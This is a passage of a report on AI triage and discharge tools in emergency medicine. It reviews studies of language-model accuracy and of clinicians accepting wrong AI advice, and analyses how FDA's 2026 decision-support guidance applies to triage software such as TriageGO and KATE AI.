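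The models tended to attribute the young women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain. For men, they still considered a tumor or other mass. The models were right that this condition is more common in young women, but those patients could still have a tumor. Missing a tumor is so much worse than a needless visit that even a small chance of one can be reason enough to send the patient in. All 630 trials used the same set of symptoms, so they show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

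### Tools for patients at home

Tools that advise patients directly have less information than a triage nurse, and their misses may go unnoticed for longer. Ashour and colleagues found that symptom checkers generally err on the side of caution, but a newer language-model tool often under-triaged the sickest patients. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two versions of it on 10,030 past emergency visits. The better one matched the recorded ESI level for 57.5% of patients and under-triaged 13.1%. It under-triaged 67.1% of level 1 patients, though nearly all of these by only one level. The version with added rules under-triaged 85.1% of level 1 patients and put 45.1% of them in level 3 or lower. When the researchers ran each of 40 written cases 20 times, this version gave each case the same ESI level every time, so repeatable answers can still be dangerous.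 Clinicians who reviewed those cases gave both versions their lowest marks for whether they asked enough questions. Even good questions can't replace an examination. The coughing patient in the ESI handbook moved up to level 2 only because a nurse checked vital signs, which a chatbot used at home would usually not have.

### From past records to waiting patients

The studies above tested language models on past records or written cases, and none let a model influence a waiting patient's care. Alexander writes that emergency rooms are starting to test AI chatbots for deciding who goes first, but does not name a hospital or describe a review procedure. There is therefore no good evidence yet on how a language model performs in live triage, or on what checks hospitals apply to it. Nurses at UMass Memorial use KATE AI but have the final say, and a hospital could apply the same rule to a language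 model.

Wong and Wong propose a more specific review, in which the model works alongside the nurse and flags high-risk patients and disagreements. In their test, such flags could have drawn attention to the seven high-risk patients whom nurses had classed as nonurgent. A cautious hospital could let the model suggest raising a patient's urgency level but not lowering it. The model's mistakes could then lengthen the line but could not directly move a sick patient down it. But a nurse might be reassured when the model raises no flag, and in other experiments language models have misled clinicians.

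Jarrett and colleagues recommend that hospitals first check any such model against the outcomes of their own past patients, and test whether a psychiatric history or a stigmatizing phrase changes its advice. The hospital would also have to keep the model version and the prompt fixed, and repeat both tests whenever either changes.

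## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

Hospitals that use triage and discharge models rely on nurses and doctors to reject wrong advice. When researchers gave clinicians wrong advice in experiments, the clinicians often followed it, even when an explanation showed that the model had used the wrong information. Clinicians also reject some good advice, so their review can add errors as well as remove them.

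### When review adds errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient. A model gets a share e of cases wrong. Clinicians catch a share c of those errors, but they also wrongly override a share w of the model's correct outputs. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and clinicians catch half of its errors. If they also override 5% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is 9.5%, slightly lower than the model's 10%. If they override 8%, the rate is 12.2%, and the hospital would make fewer errors by following the model every time.

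Review introduces as many errors as it removes when w = ec / (1 − e), where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that clinicians catch, and w is the share of its correct outputs that they override. In this example, w is 5.6%. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time and clinicians still caught half of its errors, they could override no more than about 1% of its correct outputs before review did more harm than good. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about overrides as models improve.

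But the error rate counts every error equally. Suppose the model with the 10% error rate advises on 1,000 patients, and clinicians override 8% of its correct outputs.

| | Dangerous discharges | Needless admissions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| With review | 7 | 115 | 122 |

Review prevents 13 dangerous discharges but causes 35 needless admissions, a net increase of 22 errors. That is worthwhile if a dangerous discharge is more than 2.7 times as bad as a needless admission, and few doctors would put the ratio that low. Conversely, if clinicians mostly overrode correct advice to admit, total errors could fall while more patients died at home. A hospital therefore needs to know c and w separately for advice to admit and advice to discharge.

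### A biased model with a heatmap

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part online. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

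Clinicians saw the first two cases without advice, six with a model's ratings, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six sets of ratings were deliberately biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

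Without advice, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with advice.

| Advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. At those rates, the software would improve average accuracy only if fewer than about one in five cases came with biased advice. The drop in accuracy came mainly from clinicians accepting diagnoses of conditions the patients didn't have.

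Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them. The heatmaps had almost no effect on how much participants relied on the biased models. One reason may be that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap represents and why the highlighted area is wrong.

The participants were younger than average, and they could not go back to a patient's bedside to check a doubtful finding. The cases without advice always came first, so tiredness could have lowered later scores. Tiredness can't explain much of the drop, though, because accuracy rose with the standard model in the same session.

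Other studies suggest that explanations are a weak safeguard. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

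An explanation is more useful when it points to a fact the clinician can check, as TriageGO's reasons do. With a heatmap, the clinician has to find a fault in the model, which takes a different skill from diagnosing a patient.

### Hiding the wrong advice

If clinicians can't recognize wrong advice, the software could hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states, again using cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without advice and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one of the three diagnoses. A random half of the clinicians saw the wrong predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

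The results below are for the diagnoses on which the model's advice was potentially harmful.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong advice shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong advice hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the advice stopped the overtreatment, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice. Some may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all confirmed that it meant the model was giving no opinion.

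A real system would probably do worse, because this one used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital doesn't have those diagnoses at the time. The researchers made it slightly imperfect by also hiding some correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden.

Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for physicians. The study was too small to test this difference reliably, but the difference is a reason not to assume that triage nurses would resist wrong advice as well as physicians do.

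### Wrong advice from language models

Training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from accepting wrong recommendations either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

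*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial of doctors' diagnostic reasoning in which about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Both groups received good advice on three of the six cases, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice that. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

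A study of skin disease provides enough detail to apply the error formula. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

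The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

The model was wrong in 92 of 736 cases (e = 12.5%). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases (c = 34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the model was right (w = 10.4%). Their final error rate was 17.4%, much lower than that of physicians alone (29.2%) but higher than that of the model alone. Most of the errors that review added came from physicians who kept their own wrong answer after seeing the model's correct one.

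Whether the physicians accepted the model's advice was strongly linked to the cited sources. When they had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers didn't randomly assign convincing sources, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, the result is a concern for triage systems like the one in Hong Kong, which bases its written reasons on guidelines and past cases, because such reasons could make a wrong triage level more persuasive.

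In a larger trial, physicians also often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but many AI systems working alone still did better. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not carry over to emergency care.

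The same study found that more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Reviewers can easily miss an omission because the screen shows no wrong statement to reject. In triage, the equivalent error is failing to flag a dangerously ill patient.

### Advice during an emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a decision closer to triage. The researchers showed 438 clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. The clinicians had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white and whether it described him as Muslim.

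Clinicians without AI advice showed no clear bias in deciding whether to call the police. Others received advice from a model that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for a Black man than for a white man, and 49% higher for a Muslim man than for a man whose religion was not mentioned. The bias disappeared when the same model flagged a risk of violence instead of recommending an action.

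This suggests that a triage tool might do less harm if it displayed "high risk of needing intensive care" instead of "assign level 2". But the softer wording also made good advice less effective. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.7 times as high when an unbiased model recommended it, but 1.6 times as high when the model only flagged a risk of violence. In the formula, the softer wording probably raises both c and w.

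*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested advice under time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors, watched simulated cases of badly injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarized the patient's information. In others it also recommended for or against each treatment once all the information was available. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were wrong.

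The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with the summary and recommendations than with no support (confidence interval 21% to 170%), and decisions took no longer. The summary alone made no clear difference. Clinicians did about equally well whether the recommendation was right or wrong, which may be because most had already decided. They saw a wrong recommendation before moving on in 71 decisions, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of these. Correct recommendations also had a limited effect, prompting 15 switches from wrong to right, while 51 wrong answers did not change.

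One emergency doctor said that a surprising recommendation was useful even when wrong because it "forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 participants ignored the recommendations altogether. Late advice seems to do little harm, but it is unlikely to correct many mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A hospital can therefore improve staff review by changing these conditions.

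Clinicians need time to check a model's recommendation. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaints, vital signs and history. In that time a nurse can measure a pulse again but can't investigate why a model rates the patient as low risk. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They dropped a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 assessments and corrected their own mistake in 29. They did not follow wrong advice more often under time pressure, but their errors were larger when they did follow it.

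Clinicians also need information that the model lacks. A nurse who sees only the model's inputs can catch its errors only by interpreting the same data better, whereas one who talks to the patient may notice slurred speech or learn that the pain began an hour ago. Written cases leave out this advantage, so the experiments may underestimate c. They also leave out interruptions, crowded waiting rooms and repeated false alarms, which could lower c. The screen should at least show which inputs the model used, which are missing and how old they are.

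Staff must have real authority to refuse the software's advice. Participants in the trauma experiment worried that going against a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid than senior doctors to contradict the software. UMass Memorial has promised not to punish nurses for overriding KATE AI, which addresses part of this problem. Hospitals also have to ensure that a nurse who raises a patient's triage level has somewhere to send the patient.

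Feedback is the hardest to provide, because a triage nurse may never learn that a patient rated level 4 went to intensive care that night, or that an override was unnecessary. General training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan, but regular reports on patients' outcomes might teach staff where their tool fails. One of the 18 Shanghai nurses whom Mao and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the software's "judgment logic" before trusting it. The heatmap experiment suggests that knowing where the tool has failed before may be more useful than seeing how it reaches a recommendation.

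### Designs for better review

Clinicians can be asked to record their own judgment before they see the advice, to prevent them from simply copying it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which this made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and this step raised the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians correct from 50% to 80%, but also raised the share of right ones they wrongly override from 5% to 10%. The final error rate would rise from 9.5% to 11%. That could still be worthwhile for discharge decisions if the extra errors were mostly needless admissions.

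The evidence on when to show clinicians AI advice is mixed. Doctors in Maastricht, who made their plans before seeing the advice, changed one plan in 644. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one. In a study of people without medical expertise, which Mastrianni and colleagues also cite, participants under pressure were faster and similarly accurate when they saw the advice first. It makes sense to require an independent judgment before discharge, when a doctor has more time and a mistake is harder to correct, but the delay may do more harm at the triage desk.

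Some direct evidence supports warning clinicians about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

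The trial combined the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so it can't show which one helped. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for another model to spot than errors that several models share. A flag for unusual inputs, such as an age outside the range in the training data, would instead rely on a simple check of the data. Given how clinicians responded to hidden advice, a flag that reads "Not assessed: no blood count" is safer than a blank space.

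Fixed plausibility limits suit known dangers because they don't depend on anyone's attention, though the experiments above didn't test them. Utah's pneumonia tool treated low blood oxygen as a reason to admit, whatever the risk score. A hospital could likewise block advice to discharge anyone with a very fast heart rate or a recent transplant. Such limits can't help with dangers nobody listed, and a long list would block discharge advice for many patients who could safely go home.

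A second doctor could check risky discharges. In the previous example of a hospital with 4,500 discharged patients, 500 had a predicted risk of about 8%, and 40 of them came to harm. If the second doctor recognized half of those 40 and admission protected them, the hospital would prevent one harm for every 25 reviews. Under the same assumptions, it would need 200 reviews to prevent one harm among the 3,000 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, of whom 30 came to harm. The second doctor should judge the case before learning what the first one decided, or the review may only repeat the first opinion.

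When patients are chosen for a second review by their predicted risk, those the model wrongly rates as low risk never get one. Some reviews should therefore depend on something else, such as a nurse's concern or a second visit within three days.

Auditing overrides is useful, but it misses the wrong recommendations that clinicians accept. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and clinicians override half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They then override 9.5% of all recommendations, and slightly more than half of those overrides are right. About one in 18 of the recommendations they accept is wrong. A hospital that also followed up 200 randomly chosen patients for whom staff had accepted the recommendation could expect to find about 11 of these errors. It could estimate the proportion of errors that clinicians catch sooner by planting errors in simulated cases during training,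 though staff may be more alert when they know it is an exercise.

### Whether oversight rules make patients safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Officials can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a human will catch its errors. When that person misses one, they get the blame instead of those who built or chose the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

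Green's argument concerns government, but it also applies well to hospitals. If a nurse with four minutes to decide accepts a wrong triage level, the nurse's name appears beside it in the record. Wu and colleagues similarly object that developers of medical language models expect physicians to check and take responsibility for every output, although the models can't reliably indicate when an output is uncertain.

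The main counterargument is that human review can catch problems no test was designed to find, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. However, the people who noticed that rule were studying the model before anyone used it on patients. Their discovery strongly supports expert inspection before launch, but gives less reason to expect a busy nurse to find such a flaw one patient at a time.

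Bedside review is useful because patients' conditions change and their records are incomplete. A nurse can see someone turn gray in the waiting room an hour after the model scored them. The studies in which AI alone did better than doctors with AI don't justify removing the nurse, because they used written cases that gave the software all the relevant facts.

Green's criticism is therefore most convincing against rules that require only that a clinician be present. A hospital can let clinicians reject recommendations without counting their review as a safeguard until it has measured how often that review catches wrong recommendations. If a hazard log lists "the nurse will notice" as the control for a dangerous error, it should also give the share of such errors that nurses caught in a test under realistic time pressure.

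## When US law treats triage software as a medical device

US law also relies on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Companies can sell this software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

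FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. FDA issued it on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. On FDA's reading, a tool that suggests triage levels is probably a device, because a triage nurse has too little time to check its reasoning. Hospitals already use at least two such tools, TriageGO and KATE AI, and there is no clear public evidence that FDA has cleared either.

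### The four conditions

Decision support escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
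4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

Health professionals include registered nurses, so software that advises a triage nurse can qualify for the exclusion. Symptom checkers for people at home fall outside it because they advise patients, though FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of them under a separate policy.

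Whether software meets the first condition depends partly on how often the patient is measured. FDA generally accepts a single set of routine vital signs as medical information but treats repeated measurements as a pattern. For example, software that searches hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration is a device, even if it takes the readings from the patient's record. So is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from 24 hours of repeated troponin tests, which measure heart damage. But software that uses daily results from a basic blood panel to suggest fluids for a hospital patient can still meet the condition. FDA describes a continuum from single to continuous measurements, with no exact cutoff. A triage tool that scores patients once, on arrival, could meet this condition. If it also rescored people in the waiting room from hourly vital signs, it would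 probably fail, although rescoring could catch a patient who is getting worse.

Software fails the third condition if it gives a specific output or directive instead of options for the professional to consider. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could withdraw this allowance, as Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

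FDA illustrates the allowance with pairs of similar tools.

| FDA would leave alone | FDA would regulate |
|---|---|
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |
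| Suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The first three pairs differ mainly in urgency, and the last in the kind of data.

### A tool that suggests one triage level

A triage tool might read a patient's age, main complaint and first set of vital signs, then suggest one of the five triage levels to the nurse. Such a tool probably meets the first two conditions, because its inputs are single measurements and ordinary medical information. A less obvious input, such as the number of earlier visits, might not qualify, because FDA expects well-accepted sources, such as guidelines or published studies, to support its relevance to the patient's care.

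The third condition is harder to judge. If a company argued that a triage level only sets a patient's place in line and has nothing to do with diagnosis or treatment, its software would not be making the kind of recommendation that the exclusion covers, and the company would need another reason why it isn't a device. FDA also interprets "diagnostic or treatment directive" broadly, and includes software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke center.

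The tool also suggests only one level. FDA's allowance for a single recommendation applies only if no other option is clinically appropriate, and nurses who use the ESI vary widely in the levels they assign. FDA does not explain how a developer should judge what is appropriate, as Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A developer might avoid this problem by listing two or three possible levels with a probability for each.

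That would not help with the fourth condition. FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A triage nurse has only a few minutes for each patient, and TriageGO's plain-language reasons do not add to that time, though they may be quick to read. The allowance for single recommendations covers only software that meets the other conditions, so a tool that fails the fourth condition loses that allowance too.

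Many triage decisions are quick but not critical. For example, it matters little whether a sprained ankle is level 4 or level 5. FDA also does not define "time-critical". A company could therefore limit its tool to patients whom a nurse has already judged stable. But the main safety benefit of a triage tool is that it can find critically ill patients whom nurses would miss.

FDA's other examples of regulated software include programs that use a patient's record to warn of a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, and programs that identify possible heart attacks from electrocardiogram reports and blood tests. TriageGO forecasts emergency surgery in the 12 hours after the disposition decision, a shorter period than the 24 hours in the cardiovascular example. Under FDA's interpretation, a tool of this kind is most likely a device.

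### Advice that can wait

The back pain tool in FDA's example assigns each patient with chronic low back pain to one pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, based on the patient's history, the duration of the symptoms and the findings in the record. It meets the first condition as long as it doesn't analyze scans, though it may use a radiologist's written report. It meets the second because its inputs are ordinary medical information. It gives only one recommendation, which FDA tolerates in this case. Because the problem has lasted for months, a doctor has time to check the reasoning before making a referral, so the tool can meet the fourth condition if it shows the basis for its recommendation.

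If the same software advised on back pain after an accident, FDA would regulate it, because the patient might need immediate treatment. A person who has had back pain for years and fell down the stairs yesterday fits both descriptions. The company therefore has to state clearly which patients the tool is for, and a hospital that installed it in the emergency department could easily use it on the wrong patients.

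Models that advise on discharge fall between the two tools. Doctors have more time at discharge than nurses have at triage, so they are better able to check the advice. But these models predict outcomes over periods between FDA's examples of 24 hours and 90 days, such as seven days for the imagined discharge model or 30 days for the Ontario heart-failure score. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA gives no cutoff. One example suggests that FDA interprets urgency broadly, since it counts software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings as supporting time-critical decisions.

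Part of Utah's pneumonia tool seems less likely to be regulated as a medical device, because FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a guideline-based list of test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms. The tool's advice on where to treat a patient is harder to classify, because it recommends one option and the choice can be urgent.

### What the clinician should see

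For software to meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. FDA also recommends listing the inputs, explaining how staff should obtain them and why they matter, and setting requirements for their quality.

A plain-language description of the algorithm should cover the general method, the data behind it, and the results of the studies that tested it. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data. The study results should show any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. For each patient, the screen should show the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA wants the most important information first, with further detail available, so that staff aren't overloaded.

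In one of FDA's examples, software fails this condition even though the decision isn't urgent. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But doctors can't see which inputs it takes from the record or which of them influenced the recommendation. They also don't know whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the training cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups. FDA therefore treats it as a device.

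A list of a model's inputs can reveal serious flaws, such as a sepsis model's reliance on antibiotic prescriptions. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* gives this example and says hospitals can't compare such basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on the market.

However, a clinician who has all this information may still accept wrong advice, as the heatmap experiment showed. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition, but nothing on its list requires them to measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors. The condition may therefore be too lenient on software for decisions that aren't urgent.

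### What changed from 2022

FDA published the January 6 version without asking for public comment. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington does not see it as a fundamental shift. The table compares it with the previous guidance, from 2022.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third condition, but FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate |
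| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition | FDA deleted this statement and lists some risk scores it will leave alone |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third condition | Fail the fourth condition |
| Medical information | What clinicians and patients normally discuss | Also covers other information that accepted sources support |
| Description of the algorithm | Logic or methods, data sets and validation | A summary of the general approach may be enough |

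Congress set the four conditions, so they did not change. FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions without defining which decisions are urgent. AI appears in the guidance only as one of several methods that a developer might describe. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI in the 12 months from October 2026. Until then, companies that sell language models for triage have to work from the same four conditions as other developers.

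The revision makes little difference for a tool that suggests triage levels. The FDA is now more relaxed about risk scores and single recommendations, but the tool still has to meet the fourth condition.

### The dispute over urgent decisions

The January 6 version was inconsistent because FDA had moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth but left a passage reflecting it under the third. Two days later, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested that this might be an oversight. FDA deleted the passage on January 29 and called the change a minor correction.

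In several examples, FDA still writes that urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4", without saying which. Under the fourth condition, it first excludes software for urgent decisions outright, then describes urgency as one factor it considers, along with the level of automation. Evidence that triage nurses have time to check a company's tool might persuade FDA if urgency is only one factor, but would be irrelevant if the exclusion is outright.

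Critics also object that the law doesn't mention urgency. The law firm Cooley adds in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. That is true, but acting quickly on their own judgment is different from quickly checking a model's reasoning.

Cooley also objects to FDA's evidence. FDA claims that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, but it cites only one article, from a 2004 aerospace conference, which is weak support for a rule about hospitals. The pathology experiment doesn't clearly support the claim either, since time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often.

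FDA could argue more simply that Congress exempted this software on the assumption that a clinician could review the basis of its advice. That assumption is doubtful when a nurse has only a few minutes for the whole assessment, whether or not time pressure increases automation bias. If the nurse cannot review that basis, someone else has to check the software before it reaches patients.

Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that the rule leads developers to remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts, so that their products don't count as devices. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the same complaint about companies that sell electronic records. If they are right, some patients get weaker warnings because of the rule.

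FDA does clear tools for urgent conditions, however. AgileMD (2024) announced that FDA had cleared eCART, which continuously estimates hospital patients' risk of soon dying or needing intensive care. In 2026, FDA cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026). Hospitals that use the Johns Hopkins system can apply for extra Medicare payments, which gives companies a reason to seek clearance.

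Others worry that FDA has become too permissive. Gonzalez and Newberger, who consider some of its earlier rules too cautious, warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that looser rules make AI safety research more necessary. Their concern applies most to software that FDA does not regulate, because no regulator checks its accuracy before hospitals buy it.

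### Whether triage tools have clearance

The seller's descriptions of TriageGO don't mention an FDA clearance. Beckman Coulter's *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians* presents it alongside Etiometry, a product for intensive care, and calls only Etiometry "FDA-cleared". FDA confirmed Etiometry's clearance in a letter, which found the software "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. That is a lower standard than proof that patients do better.

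Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) states that TriageGO supports clinical judgment without replacing it, and that clinicians must use their own judgment as the "primary factor". This closely follows the wording of the third and fourth conditions, which may reflect how the company sees its legal position. But a statement like this doesn't give a nurse more time, so on FDA's current reading it would probably not be enough.

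KATE AI's status is also unclear. Its maker, Mednition, says in a statement on Business Wire that 34 hospital sites use it for more than 1.5 million patient visits a year. FDA has given a breakthrough designation to KATE Sepsis, a product that looks for sepsis at triage (Dharma, *Mednition receives breakthrough device designation for sepsis AI solution*, 2023). The designation can speed up FDA's review of a device but does not permit its sale, and it does not cover the triage levels KATE suggests.

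FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes neither TriageGO nor KATE among its decisions from March to September 2025. This is weak evidence that FDA hasn't authorized them, because hospitals have used TriageGO since 2021, so any decision on it may predate this period, and FDA says the list is incomplete. The list does include products with "triage" in their names, such as Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, but these belong to a class of software that FDA defines as sorting medical images by urgency. A hospital therefore can't assume that an "FDA-cleared triage tool" is designed to help nurses triage patients.

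A missing clearance would not by itself mean that a company is breaking the law. FDA's guidance does not bind companies or FDA, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the statute. A court could decide that a triage tool meets the four conditions even if FDA disagrees. FDA may also know of a dangerous product but have more urgent cases to pursue.

The Epic sepsis model's prompts closely resemble a sepsis alert that FDA uses in its guidance as an example of a device. Suchi Saria, who led the Johns Hopkins research, said in May 2026 that no other cleared product monitors patients for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. If she is right, hundreds of hospitals have used Epic's model for that purpose without FDA clearance.

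The health secretary can bring a type of software that meets the four conditions back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The law also requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of software excluded from regulation, according to FDA.

### Software that a hospital builds for itself

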